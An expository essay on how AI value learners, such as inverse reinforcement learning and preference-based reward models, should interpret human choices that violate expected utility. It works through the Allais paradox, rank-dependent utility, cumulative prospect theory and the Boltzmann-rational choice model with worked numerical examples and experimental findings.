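# What Value Learners Should Infer from People Who Violate Expected Utility under Risk

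## Background: expected utility, the Allais choices and value learning

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from what they choose or say they prefer. One example is a program that estimates how much someone cares about speed and safety from how they drive. Another is the training process that uses people's votes between chatbot answers to produce a score for new answers. Most such systems are built on the assumption from economics that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility, apart from random error. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have known of simple choices between gambles in which many people depart from expected utility in a predictable direction. What should a value learner conclude about a person who chooses that way?

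### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the person. The expected utility (EU) of a gamble L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is the sum

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a person maximises expected utility if they always prefer the gamble with the larger sum.

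The utilities come from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the calculations below set u($0) to 0.

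In the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such numbers exist. The modern form of their theorem has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C (transitivity). If they rank one outcome between two others, they are indifferent between it and some gamble on the other two (continuity). The fourth condition is the independence axiom. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

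Independence carries most of the weight in what follows. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that the 1947 axioms did not include it and that later writers made it explicit. For any gambles p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as, for this person", and αp + (1−α)r is the gamble that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. The rationale for the axiom is that r has the same probability on both sides, so it gives no reason to favour either. r adds the same amount to both expected utilities, so it cancels when they are compared.

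### Risk aversion inside the theory

A person can be strongly averse to risk and still obey every axiom of expected utility. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root. A coin flip between $10,000 and nothing then has an expected utility of half of 100, or 50, which is also the utility of $2,500. So $2,500 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount this person finds exactly as good, although the gamble pays $5,000 on average. This person is averse to risk because their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

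Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that expected utility theory requires risk neutrality only when payoffs are measured in utility. When payoffs are in money, the theory allows risk aversion, risk seeking, or a mixture. For example, a utility function that curves one way for small sums and the other way for large ones can describe someone who insures their house and also gambles at a casino.

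This flexibility has limits. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that a concave utility function fitted to small bets can imply implausible choices about large ones. In one result that Stefánsson recounts, an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a value learner that attributes all small-stakes caution to curvature in u will predict far too much caution when the stakes are high.

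There is also a dispute about what u measures. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. The dull restaurant takes reservations, and both diners think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the dull one. If those valuations are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, Kate has violated the theory. A defender of the theory can answer that Kate's utilities differ from the valuations in the story, because she also values a reliable table or because the gap between the restaurants is smaller for her than for Nate. Since utilities in this sense come from choices between gambles, a defender can always give that answer about a single choice. A learner that sees only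 Kate's booking therefore cannot tell a modest liking for the fashionable restaurant from a dislike of chance. To show that no utilities fit, one needs at least two choices that would require incompatible utilities.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais found such a pair in 1952, using sums of 100 and 500 million francs. Most later versions use dollars. The person first chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an early experiment in which 17 of 29 people chose this way.

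Taking the sure million means that

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

With u($0) set to 0, subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides of the first choice's inequality leaves 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m), so u($5m)/u($1m) is below 1.1. Choosing a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million implies 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), so the same ratio is above 1.1. No utility function, whatever its shape, can satisfy both inequalities.

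A draw from 100 numbered tickets shows which axiom is at fault.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m for sure | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| 10% of $5m, 89% of $1m | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so by independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the top two rows are identical to the bottom two, so someone who takes the sure million should also take the 11% chance. But $1 million in the last column makes one of the options certain. Psychologists call the extra appeal of a certain outcome the certainty effect.

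The proof assumes that people believe the stated probabilities and that the money fully describes an outcome. Some philosophers reject the second assumption. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than getting nothing in a draw where nothing was always likely, because it comes with disappointment. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. But this makes it harder to learn values from choices, because a learner that may add a new feeling to any outcome can make almost any behaviour fit expected utility.

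Textbooks usually present the Allais problem as evidence about how people behave. In Mongin's reading of the 1952 Paris conference, where Allais debated the American defenders of expected utility, Allais meant it as an argument about rationality, that a prudent and reasonable person could be right to choose this way. If so, the choices count against expected utility as a standard for good decisions as well as a description of actual ones, and a learner that sets out to correct them assumes that Allais was wrong.

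A simpler problem, also due to Allais in its general form, makes the same point with smaller sums:

- $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000;
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The lower pair is the upper pair with both probabilities divided by four. In terms of independence, each upper option has been mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. An expected utility maximiser takes the $3,000 option in both pairs if u($4,000)/u($3,000) is below 1.25, and the $4,000 option in both if it is above. The person with square-root utility has a ratio of about 1.15 and picks $3,000 both times. Someone who values every dollar equally has a ratio of 1.33 and picks $4,000 both times. No ratio fits the common ratio effect, in which people take the sure $3,000 and then switch to the 20% chance of $4,000. Economists still disagree about how much of this pattern is random error, and Echenique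 and Tserenjigmid are among those who think much of it is real (*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 2026).

### From choices to values

Economists who know a person's utilities can use expected utility theory to predict the person's choices. A value learner does the reverse, inferring the utilities from the choices. AI researchers usually call the utilities a reward function, so this step is called reward inference. The evidence may be demonstrations or comparisons. With demonstrations, the person does the task and the learner looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible (inverse reinforcement learning). With comparisons, the person picks one of two options. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, uses comparisons between answers.

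Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that these methods, and several odder ones, share a form. Each treats behaviour as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members. In a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done instead. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. The usual link between the choice and the reward is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives the probability of choosing option c from a set C as

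P(c) = exp(β · EU(c)) / Σ exp(β · EU(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for human feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumer choices. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that the formula gives to the observed choices, and rescales so that the results sum to one. Reward functions that make the person's behaviour likely gain weight.

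The formula allows for random mistakes, but not for a systematic reversal of preference. Take a person with u($3,000) = 1, u($4,000) = 1.2 and β = 10. The sure $3,000 has an expected utility of 1, against 0.96 for the 80% chance of $4,000, and the formula predicts that the person takes the sure $3,000 about 60% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the expected utilities to 0.25 and 0.24, and the person now takes the 25% chance of $3,000 about 52% of the time. The preference is weaker but does not reverse, and this holds for any choice of u and β. A Boltzmann-rational person may therefore show the common ratio effect occasionally by chance, but cannot choose the sure $3,000 more than half the time in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 more than half the time in the second.

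A value learner needs some such model because choices reflect both what people value and how they choose. Suppose the learner sees someone take the sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. If the person maximises expected utility, $4,000 is worth less than 1.25 times as much to them as $3,000. But if they give the 80% chance a weight of only 0.6, the choice shows only that the ratio is below about 1.67, and they may well value every dollar equally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recount the extreme case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: behaviour alone cannot rule out that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is consistently bad at getting it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, a learner cannot use it to recover the reward from behaviour.

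Simulations suggest that a mismatch between how a learner assumes people choose and how they actually choose (misspecification) does considerable harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments in which wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational person harmed reward inference far more than the kind of irrationality affected it when the learner knew which kind it faced. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the case of risk directly, with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Some of the simulated users maximised expected utility, while others overweighted rare events and gave losses more weight than gains. For the second group, a learner that assumed expected utility inferred a reward function that led to clearly worse actions than one whose model allowed for these tendencies. For the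 first group, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate. Real people may fit neither model, so the experiment shows how much harm a mismatch can do, but not how large the mismatch is in practice.

Researchers and philosophers have defended four views of what the learner should do. The first is to keep assuming that people maximize expected utility and treat departures from it as noise. The second is to treat the departures as systematic mistakes, infer the person's underlying utilities, and choose the option that maximizes expected utility given those utilities. The third is to treat the departures as part of what the person wants, an attitude to risk that an AI acting for them should respect. The fourth is to model values and distortions separately and leave open which the AI should act on.

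## How rank-dependent utility and prospect theory explain the choices

Someone who gives an 80% chance a weight of only 0.6 can turn down the gamble on $4,000 and still value $4,000 highly. Several theories of choice build on this idea by keeping the utility function u but multiplying each utility by a decision weight, which need not equal the outcome's probability. The theories differ in how they calculate the weights, and the simplest method has a serious flaw.

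### Why the outcomes have to be ranked

The simplest method replaces each probability p with a weight w(p) and adds up w(p)u(x) over the outcomes. The probability weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, finds the idea in papers from the 1940s and 1950s. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it central to prospect theory, which they published in 1979.

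The flaw appears when a gamble has several prizes. Suppose w turns a 10% chance into a weight of 0.19 and a 20% chance into a weight of 0.26, as a standard estimate does. Ticket A gives a 20% chance of $100. Ticket B gives a 10% chance of $100 and another 10% chance of $99. A stochastically dominates B, because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance of winning $100. But this method values A at 0.26u($100) and B at 0.19u($100) + 0.19u($99), which is more, because splitting one prize into two nearly equal ones raises the total weight from 0.26 to 0.38.

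Wakker shows that some case of this kind exists for any reasonable w except w(p) = p. If w gives two chances more weight together than apart, the opposite error occurs, and lowering one prize until it equals another makes the gamble look better. With many prizes, the results become absurd. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a gamble with 99 slightly different prizes, all just above 1, each with a probability of 1%. Separate weighting values it at 6.90, more than six times its best prize.

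Kahneman and Tversky had seen the problem and assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before they evaluate the rest. Most economists found this fix unsatisfactory, according to Bernheim and Sprenger's *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020). In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed applying w to the chance of getting at least a given amount instead of to the probability of each outcome. His axioms needed a small correction, which Quiggin and Wakker supplied in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994). The theory is now usually called rank-dependent utility (RDU).

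### Rank-dependent utility step by step

To calculate the RDU of a gamble, first list its outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ. For each outcome, add up the probabilities of that outcome and everything better, and apply w to the total. Then subtract the same quantity for the outcomes that are strictly better. The difference is the decision weight:

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

RDU(L) = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ)

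The best outcome gets a weight of w(p₁). The weights add up to w(1), which is 1, and if w(p) = p the formula reduces to expected utility. This formula resolves the problem with ticket B. Its $100 prize gets a weight of 0.19 and its $99 prize gets 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. Together the two prizes have the same weight as ticket A's single prize, so B is worth slightly less than A.

The risky option in the first Allais choice, with the same estimate of w, works out as follows.

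| Outcome | Probability | Chance of at least this much | w of that chance | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| $1m | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.725 |
| $0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.088 |

The 1% chance of nothing has a weight of almost 9%, which is a strong reason to take the sure million. In the second choice, moving from an 11% chance of a prize to a 10% chance also lowers the probability by one percentage point, but w falls only from 0.195 to 0.186. A one-point change in probability therefore changes the weight about ten times as much near certainty as it does around 10%.

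RDU keeps part of the independence axiom. A shared outcome still cancels out if replacing it leaves the ranking of the tickets unchanged. In the Allais draw, the replacement changes the ranking. When tickets 12–100 pay $1 million, ticket 1 is the risky option's only losing ticket, and its zero carries a large weight. When tickets 12–100 pay nothing, ticket 1 is one of 90 losing tickets, and its zero no longer carries a large weight of its own.

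In these theories, risk aversion can come from a concave u or from a w that gives likely prizes less weight than their probability. For example, the person with square-root utility and no distortion of probabilities valued a coin flip for $10,000 at $2,500. A person who values every dollar equally but gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 values it at $4,200. Both are averse to risk, but the second person's aversion comes entirely from the weighting. Whether such weights are an error is a separate question, and defenders of risk-weighted expected utility, a theory with the same kind of formula, hold that they can be rational.

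### Gains, losses and the standard estimates

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which combines Quiggin's ranking with prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses. In CPT, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than as levels of total wealth. A value function v replaces u. It flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Gains and losses also have separate weighting functions. The calculation works down from the best outcome for gains, as in RDU, and up from the worst outcome for losses.

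Tversky and Kahneman estimated these functions:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and γ = 0.69 for losses. At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities, and lower values bend the curve more. At 0.61 the curve has the shape of an inverted S: it lies above the probabilities up to about a third and below them after that.

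The proposed explanation for this shape is diminishing sensitivity: a change in probability matters more the closer it is to either of the natural boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% adds 0.29 to its weight, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) defines a class of weighting functions by this property and uses it to explain the certainty effect.

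People who are used to risk also show the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers an Allais problem based on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, with no stated probabilities. In one choice, 68% took a sure $25,000 over an option that could pay $75,000 but paid nothing if the index rose by 30 to 35 points. The other choice removed the $25,000 that both options paid in some outcomes, and 77% took the option that could pay $75,000. Of the managers, 53% made both of these choices, which together violate independence.

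The estimates also account for people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Under them, a 5% chance of winning $1,000 is worth about $100, twice its average payoff. A 5% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about $83, so the person would pay well over the average loss of $50 to insure against it. By contrast, when outcomes are likely, people tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

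Loss aversion can explain caution about small bets without running into Rabin's problem. A person with the estimated functions would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win at least $274. For an even chance of losing $2,000, they would want about $5,500, which is the same multiple. They are cautious about the small bet because it involves a loss, and that caution does not imply that they would refuse every large bet.

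### An example person

For example, a value learner might face a person who has u(x) = x^0.88 and γ = 0.61 and chooses only between gains. Since only ratios of utility matter, we can set u($3,000) to 1, which makes u($4,000) about 1.29.

| Option | Decision weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

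The person takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second, which is the common ratio effect. Expected utility gives the chance of $4,000 0.8 times the weight of the chance of $3,000 in both pairs. This person gives it 0.61 times the weight in the first pair and 0.90 times the weight in the second.

Given these weights, anyone who values $4,000 between about 1.12 and 1.65 times as much as $3,000 will make the same two choices, which no expected utility maximiser could make together. That range includes a person who values every dollar equally (1.33) and a person with square-root utility (1.15). Even a learner that knows w exactly can therefore infer little from these choices about how this person values money.

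The example person's certainty equivalent for an 80% chance of $4,000 is 4,000 × 0.607^(1/0.88), or about $2,270. The gamble pays $3,200 on average. With the same utility function and undistorted probabilities, the person would value it at about $3,100. So the curvature of u explains only about $100 of the gap between $3,200 and $2,270, and probability weighting explains the rest. A learner that assumes expected utility would have to attribute the whole gap to u.

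Even a learner that allows for probability weighting can't always separate it from utility. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that if a gamble has only one prize above zero, raising both the weighting function w and the utility function u to the same power leaves every choice unchanged. On such gambles, the example person therefore behaves like someone who values every dollar equally and gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.61. To tell these people apart, the learner needs gambles with at least two different prizes above zero.

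The Allais choices include such a gamble, and here the example person runs into difficulty. Let R stand for u($5m)/u($1m). Using the weights above, a person takes the sure million if

R < 1 + 0.088/0.186 ≈ 1.47

and takes the 10% chance of $5 million over the 11% chance of $1 million if

R > 0.195/0.186 ≈ 1.05

Expected utility required R to be both below and above 1.1. Under RDU, the upper limit on R is above the lower limit, so some utility functions fit both choices. The example person's utility function does not. With an exponent of 0.88, $5 million is worth about 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so this person takes the risky option in both choices. A power function fits the Allais pattern only if its exponent is below about 0.24. Such a low exponent may be reasonable for sums in the millions, since a second million adds much less to most people's lives than the first. But a learner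 then cannot apply a curve estimated from modest sums unchanged to sums in the millions.

### How well the theories fit real choices

The choice patterns behind prospect theory have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as the theory predicts, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers, and 47% fitted prospect theory but not expected utility. The 47% is better evidence for a learner that has to choose between the two theories, because prospect theory also allows the answers that expected utility allows.

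The replication cannot show whether people's weights depend on rank, since the 1979 theory predicts the same patterns without rank dependence. Bernheim and Sprenger tested for it directly, using gambles with three outcomes, X, Y and Z, where Y was $24 and Z was $18. They raised Y by $5 and found how far Z had to fall to offset the increase. The size of that fall shows how much weight a person gives Y relative to Z. They then changed X to alter Y's rank. Y is the middle outcome when X is above it and the best when X is between Y and Z. Z is the worst in both cases, so under CPT only the weight on Y should change.

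Suppose that X has a probability of 40% and Y and Z have 30% each. The example person gives Y a weight of 0.16 when it is in the middle and 0.32 when it is best. To make up for the extra $5, Z would have to fall by less than $2 in the first case and by more than $3 in the second. The participants' answers averaged $4.34 and $4.32. Across all the probabilities that Bernheim and Sprenger tried, the average answer never changed by more than 3%, while they calculated that the standard estimates implied changes of 22% to 46%.

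When Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the answers showed clear distortion. This counts against defending CPT by saying that these people hardly distorted probabilities at all. The result suggests separate weighting, which has its own problem with split prizes, so they also tested what happens when one prize is replaced with two slightly different ones. Separate weighting implies that the split should raise a gamble's value, and CPT implies that it should make almost no difference, but it lowered the value. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand, and that the certainty effect may be a special case of this.

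Abdellaoui and colleagues replied that the experiment had measured shortcuts rather than preferences. Participants answered 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical gambles with only a few dollars at stake, and in every question X was the same in both options. Under those conditions, people could learn to ignore X. Earlier experiments designed to prevent such shortcuts had found that rank matters. One of them, by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, also found that weights changed even when the ranks stayed the same, which no version of CPT allows.

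Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, then ran seven new versions with training and visual displays. Five had larger prizes, and all but one required far fewer decisions. All seven also included questions in which no outcome was the same in both options. Across all versions, changes in rank altered the answers by about 3% at most. Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, objects that Bernheim and colleagues mostly increased the prizes and not the differences between the options, and that these differences are what give people a reason to think carefully. In the one version with real payments and a $20 difference, the answers did change with rank, by about 15%. But they changed in the opposite direction from what the standard estimates predict, so this version gives little support to the usual form of CPT even if the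 effect is real.

The dispute doesn't affect gambles with only one prize above zero, because RDU and separate weighting both value them at w(p)u(x). The two approaches therefore give the same results for the common ratio effect and the $2,270 valuation. For the Allais choices, separate weighting would raise the upper limit on R from 1.47 to about 1.62. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (2023), Wakker accepts that some studies find separate weighting fits laboratory choices just as well when gambles have no more than about four outcomes. He lists 59 published violations of prospect theory but argues that no better general theory is available. A learner that has to evaluate options with many possible outcomes still has a strong reason to use ranks, because without them it may infer that people prefer options that are plainly worse.

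*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier experiments used probabilities close to those in the classic examples. The study tested 20 combinations of probabilities with 2,102 people, who stated how large a risky prize would have to be to match a safer option. Both the common ratio effect and the Allais pattern appeared near the classic values. Across much of the remaining range, the common ratio effect was modest and the Allais pattern reversed. People were more willing to take the risk when the outcome shared by both options was the smaller prize than when it was nothing. No leading alternative to expected utility, including CPT, allows a common ratio effect together with a reversed Allais pattern under its usual assumptions.

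People also differed widely. The most common combination of responses made up only 15% of observations, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in people's valuations came from real differences in preference and the rest from noise. A learner that assumes everyone has the standard weighting function would therefore be wrong about many individuals, and also about the average person when the probabilities are far from those in the classic examples.

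## First view: assume expected utility and treat the rest as noise

Since no alternative to expected utility fits everyone, one response is to keep the simple model. The learner uses the Boltzmann constant β to allow for error and treats any choice that doesn't fit as a slip.

### The case for the simple model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model "deliberately minimal". It describes the model as a local approximation of a more complex process, appealing because it makes training simple.

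A simple model also needs less data. Under cumulative prospect theory, the learner has to estimate at least five quantities besides the reward from the same choices. If the person does maximise expected utility, that effort is wasted, which is why the simpler learner did better in that half of Tung and colleagues' experiment.

If the learner did not allow for error, a single pair of Allais choices would rule out every utility function. Because it does, the pair only counts as evidence against each one, and the learner can still pick the function that fits best. If the errors are random, they average out as the data accumulate. A later section covers how much of the common ratio effect is random in this sense.

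In many applications, people face no gamble that they could misjudge. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when every action's outcome is certain, a person's attitude to risk doesn't affect what they do. Probability weighting has no effect either, because an outcome that is certain always has a weight of 1. For example, someone who compares two finished chatbot answers is not choosing between gambles, though they may be unsure which answer is better.

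How accurately a learner must infer preferences depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system built to imitate people doesn't need to get their preferences right, as long as the inferred reward helps it copy them. The preferences matter when the aim is to find out what someone wants. Skalse and Abate also argue that no model of behaviour will ever be completely free of misspecification, so replacing expected utility would exchange one wrong model for another. A learner also has to make some assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites results showing that without limits on how rewards give rise to the observed signals, any fixed algorithm can fail badly in some case.

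Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes both expected utility and that people are neutral to risk in the total reward they collect. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which risk neutrality is implausible. A person can take €50 for sure or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli would expect most people to take the gamble if they had already earned €1,000, and the €50 if they had earned nothing. Their learner therefore estimates a utility curve separately from the reward, which allows for risk aversion while keeping expected utility. Testing this version gives the simple model a better chance of fitting what people do.

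### What it infers from the example person

The example person of the previous section has a utility function of x^0.88 and the standard weighting function, and values an 80% chance of $4,000 at about $2,270. Suppose a learner assumes expected utility and a utility function of the form x^a. It needs the value of a that makes the gamble and the sure amount equally good:

0.8 × 4,000^a = 2,270^a

a = ln(0.8) / ln(2,270/4,000) ≈ 0.39

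With that exponent, $4,000 is worth only 1.7 times as much as $1,000. To the person it is worth 3.4 times as much.

Suppose the learner had asked about a 5% chance of $4,000 instead. The person gives that chance a weight of 0.13 and values the gamble at about $399, twice its average payoff. The same calculation gives an exponent of about 1.30, which describes someone who seeks risk and values each extra dollar more than the last. In general, the learner infers an exponent of 0.88 × ln(p)/ln(w(p)), where p is the chance of winning and w(p) is the weight the person gives it.

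| Chance of $4,000 | Average payoff | Person's valuation | Inferred exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $399 | 1.30 |
| 20% | $800 | $868 | 1.05 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,495 | 0.70 |
| 80% | $3,200 | $2,270 | 0.39 |
| 95% | $3,800 | $3,074 | 0.19 |

The learner finds the true exponent only where the weight equals the probability, which is at about one in three. These valuations contain no random error, so collecting more of them at the same probability would only make the learner more confident in the wrong exponent.

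The wrong exponents lead to wrong predictions. With an exponent of 0.39, $4,000 is worth 1.12 times as much as $3,000, which is below the threshold of 1.25 in the common ratio problem. The learner correctly predicts that the person will take the sure $3,000, but wrongly predicts that they will take the 25% chance of $3,000. A learner that inferred 1.30 would get only the second choice right. Even a learner that knew the true exponent would get the first choice wrong if it assumed expected utility.

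Expected utility cannot fit this person's choices even if u can have any shape. A curve that is steepest in the middle fits all five valuations in the table, but it fails when the prize changes. The person is indifferent between a 50% chance of $8,000 and a 94% chance of $4,000, so under expected utility $8,000 must be worth 1.88 times as much as $4,000. They are also indifferent between a 20% chance of $8,000 and a 61% chance of $4,000, so it must be worth about three times as much. No curve can produce both ratios, and the true ratio is 1.84.

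Allowing for error doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner sees the two common ratio choices many times, equally often, and the person always takes the sure $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000. Under the best-fitting Boltzmann model, the person takes the sure $3,000 about 85% of the time but the 20% chance of $4,000 only 39% of the time. So in the second choice, the learner expects the person to prefer an option they have never chosen. It also concludes that $4,000 is worth less than 1.25 times as much as $3,000 to the person, when the true figure is 1.29.

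The model predicts that people will choose less consistently when both probabilities are divided by four, so it gives the second choice less influence on the estimate. If the second choice appeared more than four times as often as the first, the estimate would rise above 1.25 and the learner would mispredict the first choice instead.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result of this kind. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average mismatch between predicted and actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair of options by how often it occurs in the data. If the model is correct, enough data will recover the true choice probabilities for every pair that people compared. If the model is wrong, the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared. The values that a learner attributes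 to the example person therefore depend partly on which questions the person was asked.

### Tests with simulated people

In Tung and colleagues' experiment, a robot chooses among seven movements, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each movement 50 times and described each outcome by five features, including distance from pedestrians, progress towards the goal and number of collisions. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner estimates the weights from a simulated user's comparisons. When the user followed cumulative prospect theory, more comparisons did not close the gap between the two learners.

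The experiment is a weaker test of expected utility than it may seem. The expected utility learner valued each outcome by the weighted sum itself, with no utility curve that could have accounted for some of the user's caution. Tung and colleagues also scored each learner by comparing its action with the one that the simulated user would have chosen using distorted probabilities. An AI that knew the true feature weights and maximised expected reward could therefore still be penalised. That penalty is fair if the AI should share the user's attitude to risk, but not if overweighting rare collisions is a mistake that the AI should correct.

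The older simulations in *Human irrationality* covered a wider range of biases. Most used small artificial problems with ten states and two actions, in which the learner had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates. A learner that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the learner to do better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption.

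These results are less relevant to the Allais choices than the study's terms suggest. Its "prospect bias" applies a logarithmic curve to rewards and gives losses more weight, but it does not change probabilities. It was also the only bias that did not, at any strength, make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. The "illusion of control" bias is closer to probability weighting. It raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one, so a power below 1 gives unlikely outcomes extra weight. When the power was 0.1 and the learner knew about the bias, the biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Distorted probabilities therefore do not always make it harder to learn what someone values, provided that the learner knows about the distortion.

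### Adjusting the amount of noise

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model but estimate β from data rather than fix it in advance. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first asked people to pursue a reward that the learner had been given. They estimated β from how often people fell short of that reward, and the learner then used this estimate when the reward was unknown.

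In simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment. It made no clear difference when they overestimated the chance of good or bad outcomes, the simulated bias most like probability weighting. Even where fitting β helped, a learner that knew the true bias often did much better. Fitting β also helped when seven real users gave demonstrations through awkward controls, but that study tested clumsiness more than attitudes to risk.

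Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it, because a learner that treats people's choices as more reliable than they are becomes confident in whatever reward best explains their mistakes. A low β is therefore a sensible precaution, though no value of β can reproduce the example person's reversal.

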